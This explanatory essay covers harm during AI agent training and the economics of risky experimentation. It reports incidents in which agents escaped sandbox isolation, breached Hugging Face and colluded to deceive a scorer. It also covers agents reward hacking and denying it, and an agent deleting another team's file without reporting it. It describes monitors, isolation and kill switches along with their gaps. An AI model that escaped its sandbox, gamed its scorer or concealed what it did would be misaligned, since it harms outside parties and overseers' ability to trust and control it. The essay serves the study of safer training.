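A company may care less about the result of each decision than about never letting its total earnings fall far below what its current method would have brought in. Wu and colleagues (2016) studied this problem as *conservative bandits*, where the learner's total reward must at all times be at least a fraction 1 − α of what a known baseline would have earned. The learner can explore only when it has accumulated enough reward that a bad result would not break this requirement.

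Suppose each trip on the safe road is worth 20 minutes to the company, so an uneventful trip on the short road is worth 21. With α = 10%, the robot's total after t trips must be at least 18t. Each safe trip adds 2 minutes to its reserve. If the rule applies to actual rewards, the reserve must cover a crash, and a trip that ends in one is worth −4,979 minutes. The robot therefore has to make 2,499 safe trips before it can try the short road once. If the short road is good, the robot loses 2,499 minutes by waiting.

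If the rule applies to expected rewards, the robot can start much sooner. A bad short road is still worth an average of 16 minutes per trip, so the robot could use it on every second trip forever and still average 18 minutes. It would then crash about once every 2,000 trips without breaking the rule.

The stricter version limits crashes only by requiring the robot to build up enough reserve before it risks one. If it crashes on its first attempt, it has 1 minute of reserve left, and after another 2,498 safe trips the rule would let it risk a second crash. The company has then kept 90% of its income, but the rule does not limit harm to anyone else beyond the 5,000 minutes the company chose to count.

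## Harm during the training of language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. The model writes a command, such as one to edit a file or search a database, and a program runs it and returns the result as text. Unlike a delivery robot that learns on a public road, where it can cause physical damage, the agent does most of its learning inside a computer, where its developers can restore almost anything it damages.

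Training starts with a model that can already write text and code. The developers give it many tasks, each with a way of scoring the result and a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. For example, the sandbox may contain a program with a bug, and the score may be 1 if the program passes a set of tests at the end and 0 if it fails. Each attempt at a task is called an episode. After each episode, the developers delete the sandbox and open a fresh copy for the next attempt.

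In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and attempt i receives the credit

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at that task. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The model explores because it picks its words partly at random, which makes the attempts differ. But an attempt that passes by tampering with the tests also gets 0.75. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*, and training can reinforce it by accident.

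Deleting a sandbox and starting again from a fresh copy provides the reset that many learning guarantees assume, but it undoes only what happened inside the sandbox. It restores a file the agent deleted, but it can't undo an email that a stranger has already read. Harm during training therefore arises mainly when an agent's actions have effects outside the sandbox. Unlike a simulated robot, which can't drive out of its simulator, a capable agent may find a way out of its sandbox, because the sandbox runs real commands on real computers.

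### Two incidents and two pauses

The post on Jessica Taylor's idea raised the possibility that a system could escape its simulation and do real harm while still learning. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation rather than a training run. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

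In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If every episode needs 20% more computing, the same computing budget covers about 17% fewer episodes.

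On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. These times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

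The company also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, although the old run's reward already penalised such escapes. As with the Atari agents, a penalty alone had not stopped the behaviour. OpenAI rated this incident as less severe than the earlier ones, and its released products kept working. OpenAI bore most of the harm, losing 11 days and a training run. The July incident had also harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation.

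### Isolation and the 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, employee use and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does not think alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, can yet prevent harm on its own.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments used instead. The company continually has its strongest models try to break out of these environments so that engineers can find and close the gaps. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically.

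For other emergencies, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It works even if the researcher who wrote the job included no way to stop it. Output also stops if the central system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, which was the slow part in September. An automatic stop removes the wait for a person, but the monitor still has to detect the problem first.

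Many agents can also do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem. If each agent in a group that size acted every five seconds, the group would take 70,000 more actions before the halt. This system can limit how many actions follow the first dangerous one but, unlike a blocker, can't prevent that first one. Isolation works more like a blocker that forbids every action outside the sandbox, so nobody has to recognise which ones would be harmful.

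### What isolation hides

Like other simulators, an offline sandbox cannot reveal failures that depend on things it lacks, such as live websites and files that other people need. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The test revealed this failure only because the testers had thought to include another team's files as well as the agent's own.

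Other failures take time to appear. OpenAI found that when sandbox limits got in the way of one new model, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. A test that ended after a few attempts would show little of this persistence.

OpenAI deals with the trade-off by adding real conditions in stages. Before a model leaves isolation, the company tests its behavior by replaying records of past coding work. Replaying is harmless, but a record contains only the responses to an earlier agent's actions, so once the new model does something different, the testers no longer know how the world would have responded. Employees then use the model for real work, which gives it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI treats this as a large increase in risk. For coding work, it requires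 most employees to use a blocker, a program that checks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user.

A model can complete a long period of internal use without an accident and still cause many after release. Suppose employees complete 30,000 tasks without a certain kind of accident. By the rule of three, the accident rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the public then gives the model ten million tasks a day, a rate within that limit could still mean up to 1,000 accidents a day, and the public's tasks may be riskier than the employees'.

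A developer can also train the agent in real conditions but restrict the actions that can't be reversed. The agent may edit files freely, because a saved copy can restore them, but must ask a person before it sends money or publishes anything. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an agent should explore only where it can recover. It is difficult to know which actions are reversible. For example, the agent can delete a password that it posted online by mistake, but someone may already have copied it.

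### How often agents cheat

Cheating is much more common than escape, so testers can measure it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table adds the number of tasks after which a model's chance of having cheated at least once would exceed 50%, assuming the same independent chance of cheating on every task.

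| Model | Runs with cheating | Tasks until a cheat is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 |

An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks cheats 8,000 times in a million. Most of these cheats may do no serious damage, but if one in 1,000 does, there are eight serious failures per million tasks. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 375,000 runs without a serious failure. Gray Swan's test, which repeats each variant of a scenario five times, is far too small for this, and even its estimates of ordinary cheating are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

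### Why test rates do not transfer to ordinary use

Gray Swan's average gives every scenario equal weight, whereas a user may do only one kind of task. An agent that cheats half the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 2%. A user who does only that one task would still see the agent cheat half the time.

The rate of cheating also depends on the agent's instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. Under the basic version, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions,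 and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

Agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another, so testing agents alone may underestimate how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Failures that spread this way would come in bursts, so the calculation in the table, which treats each task as independent,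 would not apply.

A low measured rate may also reflect a poor detector. Testers usually rely on human inspection or an AI judge, and both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. If a judge wrongly flagged one honest run in 100, an agent that never cheated would have a measured rate of 1%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Asking agents whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, most of which would not admit it. Efroni proposes planting loopholes in the tasks and using a program that can reliably detect when an agent exploits them, though this measures only the planted kinds of cheating.

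*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The share of all tasks that end in severe harm is unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks went without incident. People are also more likely to write about a disaster than a nuisance, and the project has not verified the reports. Users reported destructive actions more often than reward hacking (622 reports against 217), so measuring only cheating may miss much of what goes wrong.

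These figures also don't measure the rate of harm during training. Gray Swan tests released models, but a model in development may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI notes in its account of the offline environments. It may therefore behave worse than the released version.

### Learning from incidents

Developers can learn only from incidents that someone notices. 北京商报 reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached systems outside the test. The two companies affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a random sample of a thousand runs would probably have included no incidents. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

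OpenAI now monitors all research use of its frontier models, and all employee use in which the models have tools. It also tests how easy each model is to monitor. A model that writes down its plan to cheat before it cheats is easier to catch. Using such evidence in training is harder, because penalising every cheat the monitor catches might teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The Road Runner agent similarly found a way of dying that its blocker did not recognise. Leaving cheating uncorrected is also dangerous. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

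OpenAI seems to have learned something from its incidents. In July, an internal service failed a day before the company began to treat the problem as a security incident. In September, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. But these are only two incidents, of different kinds, and the work done in August did not prevent the second. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its draft guidelines cover incident investigations. OpenAI describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now.

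Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Any OpenAI employee can nominate an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. The company investigates failures of its safeguards even when they did no harm, but publishes them only when it considers that possible and appropriate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the number of published cases how often safeguards fail. That number could rise because of more failures, better monitoring or greater openness.

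Independent investigators can check part of the record. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July incident. The government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute offers to help write technical standards but does not seek to impose them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

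## When training-period harm is worth its long-run gain

None of the methods described so far removes all the harm an agent may cause while it learns, so a company that uses them may still have to decide whether to send a robot down the short road and risk a crash. The decision depends on how likely the road is to be dangerous, how much damage a crash would do, and how long the company will benefit from what it learns. The *cutoff belief* is the probability of danger above which trying the road is not worthwhile.

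### The breakdown model

Economists have studied this choice as a problem of learning from breakdowns. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium batteries. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

In the model, a safe option causes a loss of s per period. A risky option causes no loss if it is good. If it is bad, it breaks down at random at an average rate of λ per period, and each breakdown causes a loss of h. The first breakdown proves that the option is bad. For the robot, a period is one trip, the safe road adds s = 1 minute, and a bad short road has λ = 0.001 and h = 5,000.

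A short-sighted robot considers only the next trip. If p is the chance that the road is bad, the expected crash loss is pλh, so the robot takes the short road if

$$p < \frac{s}{\lambda h} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.20$$

A robot that looks further ahead can plan to use the short road until it crashes and the safe road from then on. Suppose it discounts the future at a rate of r = 0.0005 per trip. If it never tries the short road, it loses a minute on every trip, for a discounted total of s/r = 2,000 minutes. If the road is good, the plan loses nothing. If it is bad, the robot loses 5,000 minutes in the crash and another 2,000 by returning to the safe road. Because the crash comes later, discounting reduces this 7,000-minute loss to an average of λ/(r + λ), or two-thirds, of its size, which is about 4,667 minutes. The plan is worth trying if 4,667p is less than 2,000, so the cutoff for p is 0.43.

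If N robots share what they learn, they all switch after the first crash by any of them. The same reasoning gives Keller and Rady's general cutoff:

$$p^*_N = \frac{(r + N\lambda)\,s}{(rh + Ns)\,\lambda}$$

Ten robots together still crash only once before learning that the road is bad, and they learn it about ten times sooner. If the road is good, all ten save time.

| Loss per crash | Short-sighted robot | One robot that values learning | Ten robots that share |
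|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 minutes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 50,000 minutes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The length of the future matters as much as the number of robots. At r = 0.0005, the future counts for as much as 2,000 undiscounted trips. For a single robot, the cutoff would be 0.96 if the future counted for 100,000 trips and 0.22 if it counted for only 100. A company that is 90% sure the road is bad should therefore try it in the first case but not in the second.

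Once a company starts sending the robot, only a crash gives it a reason to stop. Each trip without a crash lowers the estimated chance that the road is bad, so if the road was worth trying at first, it is worth using again. An estimate that starts at 0.43 falls to about 0.22 after 1,000 trips without a crash. Researchers seeking a breakthrough instead grow more pessimistic with each failed attempt, until they give up. A company whose initial estimate is above the cutoff never sends the robot, so it never finds out whether it was wrong.

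### When there is nothing left to switch to

The gain from looking ahead comes entirely from being able to switch after bad news. Suppose the robot had to choose one road permanently. A bad short road would then lose 5 minutes per trip forever, or 10,000 minutes after discounting, and the cutoff would be 2,000/10,000 = 0.20, the same as for the short-sighted robot. Keller and Rady separate the two parts in their formula for the expected cost per period:

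$$\lambda h p \;-\; \frac{N\lambda}{r + N\lambda}\,(\lambda h - s)\,p$$

The first term is the loss from committing to the risky option, and the second is the value of being able to leave it. For one robot, the first term is 5p and the second reduces it by 2.67p.

A catastrophe that ends all later choices removes the second term. Suppose a crash destroys the robot and the company can't replace it. If each trip on the safe road is worth 20 minutes to the company, the robot's future on that road is worth 40,000 minutes. Its future is worth 42,000 on a good short road and only about 10,700 on a bad one. The cutoff falls from 0.43 to 0.06, partly because the crash does more harm and partly because the robot can't use anything it learns. It has no decisions left to make after a crash, and if it doesn't crash, it keeps to the short road as planned.

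Sharing the risk doesn't help in this case either. If one robot's crash ended the service for all ten, the cutoff would be 0.05, slightly lower than for a robot on its own. The other nine would gain nothing from the lesson and would lose their own future service.

### When users decide separately

The cutoff of 0.84 assumes that one company owns all ten robots, or that ten companies act as one. If each company decides for itself, it bears all the losses from its own crashes while the others also learn from them, so each prefers to let the others go first. In Keller and Rady's equilibrium, with the robot's numbers, ten such companies all use the short road on every trip only if the chance that it is bad is below about 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.52, each uses it for only some of its trips, and above 0.52 none uses it. These companies still accept a higher chance that the road is bad than a lone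 company would, because one company's crash-free trips encourage the others to join in, and it then learns from their trips.

The companies do worse if they can see each other's crashes but not each other's trips. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016), a long period without crashes could mean that the road is good or that nobody else has started using it. Each company ends up picking a starting time at random, and all would be better off if they could see who was already using the road. A company that publishes its crashes but not its mileage leaves others with this problem.

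A regulator can also influence how long users wait. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, find that the regulator should publish bad news at once but delay good news, because more companies would wait for good news if they knew it would come out immediately. They note that regulations already require prompt reports of fatal breakdowns.

### When a crash proves less, or comes later

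In practice, even a good road has some crashes. Keller and Rady also analyse this case, but they can't give a formula for the cutoff. Suppose a good short road has one crash in 10,000 trips and a bad one has one in 1,000. A crash is ten times as likely on the bad road, so one crash multiplies the odds that the road is bad by ten. If the company was 99% sure the road was good, one crash raises the chance that it is bad from 1% to 9%. That is below even the short-sighted cutoff, which is now 11%, so the robot should carry on. A rule that stops every trial at the first accident would be too strict here.

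Trips without harm are weaker evidence of safety when harm can be delayed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the first crack appears some time before the ice breaks. In their model, a planner raises a quantity such as the temperature or the number of infected people. Raising it beyond an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that happens only later. The planner can't see whether past experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, and Liski and Salanié use the term *legacy* of the past for the probability that this has happened.

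If each trip on a bad short road had a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging the brakes so that they failed exactly 1,000 trips later, the first 1,000 trips would give no evidence about whether the road was bad. If the crashes happened immediately instead, 1,000 trips without one would lower the probability that the road was bad from 50% to 27%.

A large legacy can make the planner either more or less cautious. If cutting back would do little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe, a planner who thinks one is probably coming has little reason to give up the benefits of continuing. If cutting back would reduce the damage, the planner should do so at once, wait for the legacy to shrink, and then resume. The best policy in an epidemic can therefore be to impose a strict lockdown and later let infections rise, even if the planner's priorities never change. Such a pause is never optimal in the basic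 breakdown model, because that model assumes that the harm from each trial shows up immediately.

### The value of waiting

A company may also be able to learn without sending a robot. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and more can be learned before making it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for land that someone may develop now or later but can never restore.

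Suppose the company could move its depot to a site that the robot can reach only by the short road, and could never move back. It plans 10,000 trips and thinks there is a 15% chance that the road is bad. Moving now would save an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 minutes per trip, or 2,500 minutes in all, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But after the first 1,000 trips, the company will learn from an engineering survey whether the road is bad. If it waits until then, it will move only if the road is good, and save an average of 0.85 × 9,000 = 7,650 minutes.

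Fisher defines the *option value* as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B(0), B(1)\}\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B(0)],\, \mathbb{E}[B(1)]\big\}$$

where B(0) is the later benefit of staying and B(1) is the later benefit of moving. The first term chooses after the survey and the second chooses before it. The difference is never negative, because a person who knows the answer can always do at least as well. Here it is 7,650 − 2,250 = 5,400 minutes, far more than the 250 minutes the company expects to give up by waiting for 1,000 trips. The company doesn't have to be averse to risk for this to hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the tendency to delay irreversible investment holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

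The argument depends on the survey. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting. If trips on the short road are the only source of information, a company that waits will know no more in a year than it does today. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting can do irreversible damage. If governments delay cutting emissions until they know more about the climate, the planet keeps warming. The chapter also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly mattered considerably more.

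### Should society adopt AI quickly or slowly?

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions because they assume people learn differently. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors already using the technology will be unable to abandon it. People become more confident that no disaster will come as time passes without one, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

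In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times what the technology produces there. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

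A technology that improves faster spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power. With their discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, compared with 500 times for damage that grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow, but a short delay loses only a small part of them. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

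Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms appear only when people use the technology. In this model, society chooses what share x of possible uses to allow in a first period. Each use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If the technology is harmful, society finds out before the second period with probability x, so the chance of discovery rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

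If society can abandon the technology afterwards, full adoption has an expected value of b − μd in the first period, where μ is the chance of harm. In the second period, society keeps the technology only if it is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the discount factor. Adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive, that is, if

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d + \delta b}$$

Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above gives a plus. With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a society that ignores learning. As with the robot, it can be worth accepting an expected loss now to find out whether the technology is safe.

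If society can't abandon the technology, the best policy in Gans's model is to allow some uses in the first period but not all. With the same numbers and a 15% chance of harm, society should allow about 73% of uses, compared with all of them if it could learn nothing. With a 22% chance, it should allow about 44%, compared with none if it could learn nothing. The next table shows how learning changes first-period adoption in the model. "Optimistic" means that adoption would be worthwhile even without learning.

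| | Society learns by using the technology | Society learns as time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

The disagreement shows up in a single symbol. In Keller and Rady's model, the chance p that the risky option is bad falls, as long as nothing goes wrong, at the rate

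$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -K\lambda\,p(1-p)$$

where K is the total amount of use. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same equation without K. In their model, people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they name learning from early adoption as a subject for future work.

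A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone write malicious code, but Gans thinks laboratory tests work less well when harm depends on how people respond, as when students with access to AI lose motivation. The isolated sandboxes used to train AI agents have the same weakness.

But learning from use doesn't necessarily require *wide* use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of possible uses society allows, but for many harms it depends on the number of trials. If a country makes a billion deliveries a year, a pilot covering one in 10,000 produces 100,000 deliveries, far more than the roughly 3,000 it usually takes to reveal a crash rate of 1 in 1,000. Wide adoption is necessary only for discovering harms that a pilot can't produce, such as those that arise when millions of people or agents interact. Wide adoption is also most dangerous when harms appear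 late, because a great deal of damage may already be on its way when people first notice it.

### Those who gain and those who are hurt

The calculations above add everyone's gains and losses together, but the company makes the decision, and it may not count losses that fall on others. If it bears only 2,000 of the 5,000 minutes lost in a crash, its own cutoff is 0.75 instead of 0.43. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy, where firms that ignore part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with sectors where it does great social harm among the first to use it. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

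Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector by the expected damage its firms leave out of their decisions. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough. A tax would make the company count all the damage from a crash, but it wouldn't compensate the person the robot hits unless the government passed the money on.

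Even if the company counts every loss in full, some people will object to adding up gains and losses this way. With 100 robots instead of ten, the cutoff rises from 0.84 to 0.98, because a single crash can now benefit 100 robots' later trips. With enough customers who each save a minute, the trial is worthwhile under the model even if the road is almost certainly bad and the crash will almost certainly hurt someone. Many moral theories reject this kind of reasoning. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) describes the view that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing, and argues for training AI systems to treat some acts as forbidden whatever their benefits.

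Barrington thinks such a ban would also make exploration safer with little loss, because extremely harmful acts are very unlikely to turn out best. This argument is convincing for plainly harmful acts, but turning onto the short road isn't plainly harmful. The ban would forbid driving to the supermarket if it covered every act with any risk of killing, and would permit almost anything if it covered only acts that are *certain* to kill.

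Barrington's solution rounds the expected violation of a duty to the nearest multiple of some number, then chooses between acts that round to the same value by their ordinary benefits. If the robot rounds to the nearest 0.01 of a crash, a trip on a bad road, with 0.001 expected crashes, rounds to zero and is allowed. The rule also allows a thousand such trips, taken one at a time, though together they cause one crash on average. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risk. Someone still has to choose how coarse to make it, and that choice sets how much risk the robot may take for convenience, much as a cost limit implies a price for harm.

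### What clinical trials do differently

Medical researchers also learn about harm by exposing people to it, but they don't decide whether to run a trial by its total benefit alone. Participants in a clinical trial hear about the known risks, agree to take part, and may leave at any time. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, holds that the search for knowledge must never take precedence over the rights and interests of participants.

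Many ethicists also hold that doctors should assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. For the robot, this condition resembles the short-sighted cutoff of 0.20. Below that cutoff, the trip itself is expected to do more good than harm, but between 0.20 and 0.43 the trip is worthwhile only because later trips benefit from the information. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials choose to accept risks for the benefit of others, but a pedestrian on the short road has made no such choice and can withdraw from the experiment only by staying off the street.

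Asking everyone who might cross the road for consent would be impractical. Societies also let learner drivers practise in traffic without asking, but most of the people learners endanger once learned to drive themselves or benefit from others having learned. The case for training a delivery robot on public roads is weaker if it mainly serves one neighbourhood and drives through another. A city could partly make up for this by requiring a public decision before the trial, publishing the results, and guaranteeing compensation.

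Researchers also decide in advance when a trial should stop. An independent committee often reviews the results at intervals and can recommend ending the trial if the treatment is harmful, clearly works, or is unlikely to be settled either way by the trial. The committee usually demands stronger evidence of benefit at early reviews, since repeated looks at the data make it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. It may accept weaker evidence of harm. A company that plans to stop after the first crash has a simpler rule, but it also decides what counts as a crash and has an interest in continuing.

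Some stopping rules fail because the next trial starts before the harm from the last one is visible. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody, TGN1412, in quick succession, before the first volunteer's reaction was clear. All six became critically ill. Regulators later recommended leaving time between dosing one early participant and the next. Liski and Salanié study the same problem of delayed harm, though the delay in London was only a matter of hours.

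Even well-run trials are usually too small to rule out rare harm. Doctors therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and patients outside any trial help reveal the remaining dangers.

### The harm done by delay

Caution also harms people. While a trial continues, patients outside it go without a treatment that may work, and RAND, a policy research organisation, has estimated how many more people might die if we wait for better self-driving cars. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI far more capable than humans in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and such an AI might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

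Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if a successful launch ended ageing. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then adds the possibility of waiting while researchers make the system safer. An average of 40 years left means a risk of death of about 2.5% a year. If a year's work would reduce the risk of a fatal launch from 50% to 45%, the chance of success rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of success rises by only about 1%, less than people lose by waiting. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is usually less than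 ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years of life lengthens it.

This is the same problem the robot faces, except that nobody survives the catastrophe to learn from it. Waiting helps only if researchers can make the system safer before they launch it. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would allow a risk of at most 33%.

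The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, whereas whoever launched such a system would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather wait. The average also hides who gains most. An 85-year-old may have little to lose from an early launch, while a five-year-old would probably live to see a later, safer one. Barrington argues that, just as we don't let elected officials simply maximise expected value, we should place limits on anyone who builds technology that affects all of humanity.

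Bostrom counts only people alive now. A reply in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, describes this as one possible part of a fuller moral view, without calling it the correct one. Counting future generations as well can shift the balance far towards caution. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

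## Self-driving cars: crashes now against lives saved later

The delivery robot's numbers are hypothetical, but self-driving cars pose the same choice in real life. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and human error contributes to most crashes. Releasing a dangerous self-driving car would add to these deaths, but delaying a safe one would also leave people to die in crashes it could have prevented.

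### Why road tests cannot settle the question in advance

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ as the chance of a death per mile, the rule of three gives the distance without a death needed for 95% confidence:

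$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - F)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

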